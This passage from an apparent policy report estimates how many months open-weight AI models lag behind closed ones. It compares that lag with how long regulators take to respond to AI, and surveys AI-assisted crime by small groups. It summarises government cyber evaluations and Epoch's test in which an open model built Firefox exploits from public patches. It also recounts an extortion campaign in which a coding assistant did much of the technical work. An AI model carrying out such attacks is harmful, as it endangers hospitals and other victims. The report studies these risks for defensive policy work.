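These figures give the age of the abilities that open models have now, and the newest abilities may take longer to arrive. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AISI had seen. Three months later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an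 average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The lag for this ability had reached three months and had not ended, so its full length was still unknown (right-censored).

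| Date of estimate | Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models for one gaming card, general tests (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tests (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
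| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why small groups can gain a great deal without catching up. As chips get cheaper and training methods need less computing, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls. More people can then afford to reach that level (the *access effect*), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, and they usually reach new capabilities first.

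In an invented example, a new capability costs $90 million to train, and efficiency triples every year.

| Year | Cost of the original capability | Computing that $90 million buys, relative to year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 million | 1 |
| 1 | $30 million | 3 |
| 2 | $10 million | 9 |
| 3 | $3.3 million | 27 |
| 4 | $1.1 million | 81 |

A laboratory with $10 million can train the original capability in year 2. By then, a leader that still spends $90 million has nine times as much effective computing as at the start, so the small laboratory remains two years behind. If the leader also triples its budget every year, the lag grows. The leader's year 1 model uses nine times the original effective computing, which the small laboratory can't match until year 4, three years later. By then, however, anyone with $1.1 million can train the original capability.

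Epoch AI's data suggest a similar fall in the computation needed to train a comparably capable model. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, though that estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. Part of the reduction may come from copying, since developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers.

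Models also get cheaper to use. AISI compared the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model five months newer, cost $0.28. With $1,000, a group could run 80 of these tasks on the older model or about 3,570 on the newer one. Other comparisons showed smaller gaps. For example, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

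A three-person group relies on a company such as Z.ai to train models like GLM-5.2 and give them away. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The lag therefore depends on what a few large firms choose to release, as well as on the cost of computing. If two or three of them stopped releasing their best models, small groups could fall much further behind, although they would keep every model already published.

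### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner describes an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. This time is valuable to defenders if a dangerous capability is going to spread anyway.

Toner distinguishes policies that control a fixed capability from policies that control the frontier. To keep one capability, such as writing a certain kind of computer virus, away from small groups for good, a government in the example above would have to watch everyone with $90 million in year 0 and everyone with $1.1 million in year 4. Eventually it would have to police ordinary computers. A policy aimed at the frontier has to cover only the few companies that can afford the newest models, but it keeps each capability scarce only for a limited time. A government can use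 that time to build defences.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by guarding their models against theft and delaying open release, which postpones wide availability. Governments and defenders can lengthen it by testing models before they go on sale, so that they find out about a capability sooner. If hospitals need nine months to replace a vulnerable system and the buffer is six months, they are exposed for three months. Delaying open release by two months and warning the hospitals one month earlier would together remove the exposure, but neither would be enough alone.

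AISI similarly describes the cyber lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A hospital that has neither access nor a warning gains nothing from the lag.

Toner doubts that buffers will be enough if AI progress becomes very fast. At 14 index points a year, a six-month buffer covers seven points of progress. If the pace doubled, defenders would have to prepare for 14 points in the same six months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind, which was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

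*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability without changing how widely it has spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it when someone tries it, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, police could deter AI-assisted ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by making ransoms harder to collect. Software companies could fix the flaws that let attackers in, and hospitals could keep separate backups to restore their records the same day.

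Only some of these measures need to be in place before the buffer ends. Fixing a flaw helps most before criminals can exploit it, but a backup is still worth making years after the capability has spread. Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, work out responses and put them into practice. If one cycle takes two years, as many of the legal responses to crypto and ride-hailing did, a six-month buffer will end before the first cycle does.

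### Better scores on public tests

Most benchmarks are public, so developers can train for them, deliberately or by accident. Around May 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot freely download. The lag is the number of months between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open model to do so. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

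Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. Some private question sets have also partly leaked, mostly to the makers of closed models.

CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it found the same pattern. On three public sets of school-competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 and the best closed models all scored between 95% and 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

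Training to the test is only part of the explanation. When every model scores above 95%, the test is too easy to separate them, even if the questions are new. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI (2026) had reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while AISI found the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. An estimate of how far behind a model is may not be useful unless it names the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

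The data also leave out unreleased models. Laboratories don't always publish their best work, so a capability may exist for months before the first closed model with it goes on sale. The time from invention to open release is therefore longer than the measured lag, but defenders can use the extra time only if the laboratory tells them about the capability.

### From access to effective use

A good benchmark score also doesn't show that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it caused a sensation in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, a useful open model arrived about a year and a half after an impressive one. They also argue that each benchmark is tied to the period in which it was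 made, so a single set of tests can't track the lag across several years.

How reliable a model has to be depends on the user. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten. A bank would not buy software that works one time in ten, but an attacker might use it because failed attempts cost little. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AISI estimated that a full run of the same exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten runs at that price would cost about $460.

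One success is not enough to establish the 10% figure, and the exercise was easier than a real attack. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. A group that tried to attack a real company ten times might be caught on the second attempt. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it initial access.

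### Slow diffusion through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that measurements like these are weak evidence of how soon AI will change the world. They distinguish new methods, such as a better model, from the applications people build with them and from the adoption of those applications. Methods can improve very fast while the later steps take years or decades, because people have to learn new skills, organisations have to change how they work, and regulators and customers want proof that a product is safe.

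Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same gap between access and use in AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

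The 2026 evidence on open models is mixed. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, wrote in August that most of the *tokens* (chunks of text) that AI processes in working products now go through open-weight models. Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Hardly anyone had used open-weight models for serious work 18 months before.

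Token counts measure volume, though, and a few heavy users can produce a lot of it. One run of the simulated network attack may use 100 million tokens, so 40 trillion would cover 400,000 runs, perhaps for a handful of customers. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue in 2026 above $65 billion. The periods differ, and revenue understates the use of free models because hosting companies collect much of the money. Still, many customers would evidently rather pay for the best closed model than switch to one a few months behind.

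None of this shows how quickly a small group can adopt AI, because a small group doesn't have to wait for the economy to reorganise. Three people can change how they work in an afternoon because they have no procurement department or staff to retrain. Criminals also don't wait for a regulator's approval. If 1% of a million small firms learn to use a new model well within six months, an economist would rightly call adoption slow, but 10,000 firms would already be using it well.

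Slow adoption elsewhere can even help early users. In the model of the usable window, it delays the response of competitors and defenders, while *D* and the group's own build-up time stay short. In Epoch's October 2026 test on Firefox security fixes, for example, an open model produced working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies more strongly when a group's plan depends on other people changing. A start-up that sells an AI diagnosis tool to hospitals has to wait for the hospitals, however quickly its own staff work. The ticket founders depend less on such changes because their software works with existing websites. They could probably write it in a few days with a downloaded model, but they would still need a bank that would take their money and resellers who trusted them.

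## Dated records of how fast institutions have responded to AI

Open-weight models take three to twelve months to catch up with the best closed ones, and very few legislatures can write a statute in that time. The survey of AI rules that found no agreed standard of adequate regulation also tried to measure how late the rules come, using a small dataset posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

### Six milestones in four jurisdictions

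The dataset covers six AI milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving cars and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. For each milestone, the author looked for the dates of the first public announcement, the first formal recognition by an authority and the first binding rule in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China. Cases with no binding rule in effect by 31 December 2025 are right-censored, meaning the lag is known only to extend past that date.

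China had the shortest median time from announcement to binding rule, at 10.2 months. The EU's estimated median is between 32.1 and 62.2 months. The United States and Britain have no median because too many of their cases were unfinished. The United States regulated self-driving cars within 24 months, compared with 9.5 months in China. By the end of 2025, no jurisdiction had a binding rule in effect on the biological risks of programs like AlphaFold 2.

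Another passage gives China's median as 31 months and the EU's as at least 62, and attributes the Chinese figure to a "collapsed milestone analysis". The paper does not explain this term or the discrepancy, but the dates suggest that "collapsed" may mean one milestone for each field: self-driving cars, language models and protein prediction. China took nine and a half months to respond to the first and has not finished responding to the third, so the median would be its response time for language models. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, on 28 May 2020, and China's rules on synthetic media took effect 31 months later, on 10 January 2023.

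The European figures fit the same reading. EU duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 62 months after the GPT-3 paper and 32 months after ChatGPT. If this reconstruction is right, China's median lag triples when several language models are counted as one milestone rather than as separate ones.

Counting the lag for each milestone separately also makes responses appear to get faster. The dataset lists China as responding to ChatGPT in 8.5 months and to GPT-4 in 5.0, but both lags end on the day the same regulation took effect. The second is shorter only because GPT-4 came out later. The author acknowledges that the apparent acceleration for later milestones is probably an artefact of this kind.

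The recognition dates are just as doubtful. The dataset counts the EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 as recognition of ChatGPT, 19 months before ChatGPT existed. But the draft had no provisions for general-purpose models, and negotiators added a chapter on them only after ChatGPT became popular.

Counting from the announcement also overstates the window for small groups. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, so a European start-up without an invitation had about 44 months before the EU's duties began, rather than 62.

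### Four responses to ChatGPT

The author also counted the days from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to the first responses. The four counts are arithmetically correct, but each ends at a different kind of event.

| Place | Days | What happened on that day | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 120 | The data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | OpenAI blocked Italian users until day 149 |
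| China | 258 | Rules on generative AI took effect | Companies could open approved chatbots to the public |
| United States | 334 | President Biden signed an executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| European Union | 373 | Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act | The Act entered into force on day 610; duties on model developers began on day 976 |

If the EU's response were measured to the same kind of event as China's, its figure would be 976 days instead of 373. The dataset also puts China's draft rules at roughly 170 days, but the Cyberspace Administration of China published them on 11 April 2023, day 132.

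OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so China's rules did not end a period of unregulated operation for it there. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had limited its own chatbot to invited testers since March 2023 and opened it to everyone 16 days after the rules took effect. The rules set the terms on which Chinese developers could operate, somewhat as California's permits did for ride-hailing companies.

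Italy's order followed a leak of users' data on 20 March 2023. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the authority found OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, did not inform the people concerned and did not check users' ages. The authority acted under an article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that lets it limit a company's data processing. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it.

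OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Italy's privacy regulator took much longer to penalize the company. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published that December, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court's reasoning, published in May, was that Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI. The annulled decision had been the only final one by any European privacy regulator about ChatGPT's launch.

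The dataset's EU median excludes the Italian order because it covers only rules written for the new capability. By that measure, Europe took 32 months to respond to ChatGPT, although EU privacy law had forced changes to the product within five months.

### American federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), analysed 684 American federal documents about AI, including proposals and enacted measures, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It counted how many documents mentioned each of 24 risks, and how many of those discussed the risk in detail. It then compared how much the documents covered each of 14 sectors with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was.

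Fraud and scams appear in 160 of the documents (23%), but only 62 (9%) describe specific measures against them in any detail. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to this risk, yet only a fifth of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. Just nine documents mention the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

The collection leaves out general laws against fraud, and finance already has many rules of its own, so these figures don't show that banks are unprotected. A language model classified the documents, after researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. Every document also counts equally, so a minor bill has the same weight as a major executive order.

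Hung and colleagues give three examples of the time from proposal to enactment (435, 445 and 664 days) but no average. The 664-day measure was for research fellowships in flood forecasting and mentions AI as a possible research topic. Another set up AI training for federal purchasing staff, and the third concerned systems used against human trafficking. None of these measures would have restricted the ticket founders. Because the examples measure time to enactment, they exclude bills that never passed.

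Hung and colleagues compare these delays with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

Bengio and colleagues give an example of how a rule can become outdated. Some laws decide which models need extra safety measures by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model's answers by using more computing when it runs, so a model below the threshold may become more capable than legislators expected. Even a law passed on time could therefore fail to cover models that need the extra measures. Bengio and colleagues also point out that acting too early can entrench measures that don't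 work.

### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts strict conditions on "high-risk" ones such as software that sorts job applications, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. It entered into force 39 months after the proposal, but its parts start to apply on different dates.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Months after the proposal |
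|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, including social scoring | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Most transparency duties, and fines for those developers | August 2026 | 63 |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images of people without consent, or of children | December 2026 | 67 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
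| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The two delays for high-risk AI come from an amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun. The EU took about eight months to postpone the obligations, compared with more than three years to write them.

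The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the amendment. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and certify companies. Both problems arose after the law passed, so a dataset that stops at enactment would miss them. A three-person company selling software that ranks job applicants now has another 16 months without these duties, although discrimination and privacy laws still apply.

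Legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only bought time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. People who want stricter regulation could object to the delay for the opposite reason. But enforcing the duties in August 2026 would have required companies to comply without the standards meant to show them how, which is hardest for small firms without lawyers.

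The ban on sexual images is the part most likely to reach small groups. It covers anyone who sells a system intended to make such images, anyone who uses AI to make them, and developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. When people have circumvented those precautions, the regulation takes into account how the developer released the model, including whether it was open source. But copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

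*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, a simulation published in 2026, used the Act's dates to compare legislating sooner with putting a law into practice faster. In the model, passing the Act a year earlier cuts the total "social burden" by 64%, while shortening its introduction from two years to one cuts it by 30%. Most of this difference comes from the assumption that the midpoint of the institutional response falls halfway through the introduction. Passing the Act a year earlier therefore moves the midpoint a year earlier, but shortening the introduction moves it by only six months. The simulation contains no data on actual harm.

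### American statutes

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it will be the first state law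 to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, so they don't end any advantage small groups have. A three-person company that rents such a model has no new duties under them. The laws may affect it indirectly if a developer adds safeguards or cancels accounts, but it can avoid those controls by downloading an open-weight model. Even Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, was well below New York's revenue threshold in 2025.

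The federal Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, applies to individuals. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar first introduced the bill in June 2024. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and they introduced it again in January 2025. It became law four months after the second introduction and 11 months after the first.

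A free program for putting one person's face on another's body appeared in January 2018, long before either bill. Ordinary users could therefore make these images 88 months before the federal crime existed. Authorities could act sooner under existing law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used existing laws, including California's unfair competition law, to sue the operators of 16 websites that used AI to "undress" people in photographs.

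### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told them that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans and that they should save their vote for November, although people who vote in the primary can still vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden.

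Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. The magician said he used ElevenLabs software to make it in less than 20 minutes for about a dollar. Kramer later said he had spent about $500 in total and had wanted to warn the country about AI.

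The state attorney general's office announced an investigation the next day and told voters to ignore the message. This was probably the only official response early enough to help anyone before the vote. On 8 February, 18 days after the call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one in an automated call to a mobile phone. The public learned that Kramer was responsible about two weeks later, when NBC News identified him after the magician came forward.

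The FCC could rule so quickly because it had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November, and because the old statute already covered any "artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever technology produces it. Kramer's message was a recording, so the statute arguably covered it even without the ruling. The ruling mainly removed a possible defence for future callers, including those whose AI speaks live.

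In September 2024, eight months after the call, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, which was already illegal, and did not depend on the ruling about AI voices. Kramer said he would not pay, and the FCC cannot collect an unpaid fine without the Justice Department's help. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' caller IDs more strictly.

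New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. On 13 June 2025, almost 17 months after the call, a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts.

Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. The call is therefore weak evidence that one person with a cloned voice can change an election, but much better evidence that one person can reach thousands of voters for a few hundred dollars before any regulator can intervene. The settlement with Lingo may do more than the fine to prevent another such call, because someone planning one can ignore a ruling but still needs a phone company to carry it.

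### Subpoenas and statements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The agency had begun its investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC did not have to wait for Congress because it is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

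A formal investigation like this one counts as a substantive response by Liu's test, but it does not yet restrict what anyone can do with AI. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, and any order to change a product would come later, if at all. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. Small groups would notice only if those changes affected the services they rent.

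The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, responded even faster. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The results included a faster quantum algorithm for some of the underlying mathematical problems. On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

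The three days were enough because cryptographers had already studied such methods for years. NIST had started a public competition for them in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. A panel of cryptographers assessed Anthropic's results and found that the new algorithm does not break the two main lattice standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue switching to the new methods.

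According to NIST's statement, the new standards still look safe, but they protect a hospital only once it has installed them. To do that, the hospital has to find every device that uses the old methods, wait for suppliers to update them, and replace the devices that suppliers no longer support. If this takes four years, a statement that arrives in three days instead of three months shortens the total by about 6%. In this case the delay would not give small groups an immediate opportunity, because the new attack needs a large quantum computer, which they do not have.

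### New statutes and existing powers

The next table shows how long some of these responses took, counted from when small groups could first use the capability. For voice cloning, the count starts in January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its software to the public.

| Capability | Response | Legal basis | Months | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Italian order, March 2023 | Existing | 4 | OpenAI |
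| Chatbots | EU duties on model developers, August 2025 | New | 32 | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Chatbots | California's SB 53, January 2026 | New | 37 | Mainly large developers |
| Voice cloning | FCC ruling, February 2024 | Existing | 12 | Anyone making automated calls |
| Fake sexual images | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | New | 88 | Anyone who publishes them |
| Fake sexual images | EU ban, December 2026 | New | 107 | Sellers, developers and users |

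Institutions responded much faster in these cases when they used existing powers, as they did with bitcoin exchanges and Napster. The FCC's response looks slower here than in most accounts of the robocall because the usual count of 18 days starts from the first famous misuse, and anyone could have made the same call during the year before that.

The comparison still makes existing powers look better than they are, because authorities use an old law only when one fits, so the quick cases are partly the easy ones. The biological risks of protein-design software are a harder case, and the dataset contains no binding rule on them from anywhere. An old law may also prove not to fit, as happened in Italy when the court annulled the fine. Statutes take longer, but they can create duties that no existing law contains, such as independent audits.

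Existing powers also began as slow legislation. The GDPR took more than six years from proposal to application, and Italy could act within 120 days of ChatGPT's release only because the regulation already applied. The AI Act may allow an equally quick response to some later capability if its wording still fits. The American phone law still covered AI voices after 33 years because Congress had described what the listener hears. A threshold based on training computation may not last nearly as long.

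## Observed uses of AI by small groups before rules or defences caught up

Laws on AI take months or years, but a software company can repair a security flaw within days. It also records when it published the repair and when it sent the new version to users. The most exact measurements of how long a small group can use AI before defenders respond therefore come from cybersecurity. For extortion, business and trading, the evidence is mostly single cases, as with the New Hampshire robocall.

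### Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users

When Mozilla's programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the change appears in the public source code before Mozilla releases the fixed version. Mozilla describes such changes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but anyone who works out what a change is for can attack people still using the unfixed version. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the *patch gap*.

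This window opens at the time stamped on the change and closes for each user when the new version installs, so measuring it doesn't require judging when somebody should have acted, as measuring Ogburn's lag did. If Mozilla publishes a fix at 9:00 on a Monday and ships it at 9:00 the following Monday, the gap is 168 hours. A group that needs 12 hours to turn the fix into a working attack has 156 hours left to use it, one that needs 48 hours has 120, and one that needs a month has none.

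Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could work that fast. They and three colleagues at Epoch AI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a copy of each Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information public on its release day. They told the model to look for fixes missing from that version and gave it no more help. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

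GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The six versions were current for 40 days in total, until the next release on 27 October. A group that started work on every release day would have had a working attack for at least 28 of those days, for about $6,000.

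The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or about $17,000 per version. A criminal group could skip some of this work but would have to pay for its own failed attempts. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, without success. To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, so the same approach should now be harder.

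Earlier tests had used closed models. In one, which InfoQ (2026) reported in March, Claude produced two working attacks on Firefox after hundreds of attempts and about $4,000 in fees. Anthropic later gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight. The tests differ too much to show a trend in cost. The important change by October was the use of a model that was free to download, so no developer could cancel an attacker's account.

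Real attackers can be just as fast. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in less than 10 hours. These times don't show how many people were involved or whether they used AI.

Companies often remain exposed long after a fix is released, because somebody has to install it. Qualys, a security firm, analysed more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations. According to VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*, the share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure rose from 56% to 63% over four years, although the organisations were handling 6.5 times as many. Weekly browser updates shorten the patch gap for home users but do little for a hospital that needs a month to test each update.

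### Extortion and theft by very small teams

Anthropic reported the best-known criminal case in August 2025. A cybercriminal, apparently working alone, had used its coding assistant to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The assistant did much of the technical work and analysed the victims' financial records to suggest ransom amounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a tool to detect similar activity.

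Extortion of this kind used to need several people with different skills, so the case is good evidence that AI can replace some of them. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid, so it is unclear whether the extortion was profitable. The same report described a person in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy and seemed unable to write its harder parts without AI.

In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking person or small group that had broken into more than 600 corporate firewalls in over 55 countries in just under six weeks, probably in preparation for ransomware. The intruders used commercial AI services to help plan the work and write the software. They got in through weak passwords, and gave up when a target was properly protected. AI mainly let them try far more targets than a few people normally could, using a weakness that had existed for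 years and that any company could already have fixed.

Police reports are rarer and usually concern smaller sums. In late 2023 Chinese police arrested four people for using ChatGPT to improve ransomware and demanding about $20,000 from a company in Hangzhou. In February 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16, who had used ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into customers' accounts at a mobile-phone company. The boys made roughly $50,000 by reselling phone lines opened in those customers' names. They already had stolen passwords and a working idea, so it is unclear how much they would have made without AI.

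### A steady share of a growing total

If small groups everywhere were using AI in this way, attacks on software flaws should be rising. Researchers are finding more flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 published in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, and that the firm puts the share attackers exploit at a steady rate of about 1.4%.

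When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, twice as many flaws are exploited. At 1.4%, about 670 flaws from the 2025 total would be exploited, and about 1,400 from the 2026 total.

VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, 1.8% of that year's total. Going from 884 to 1,400 would be a 58% rise, but the real increase was smaller because the share has not been steady for long. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows it falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Counts by Cisco's research unit Talos (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*) and by Google (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*) also show exploited flaws increasing.

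| Who counted | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Talos | Autumn 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | Monthly average, January to August 2026, with 2025 | Not given on this basis | Up 71% (from 10.5 to 18 a month) |

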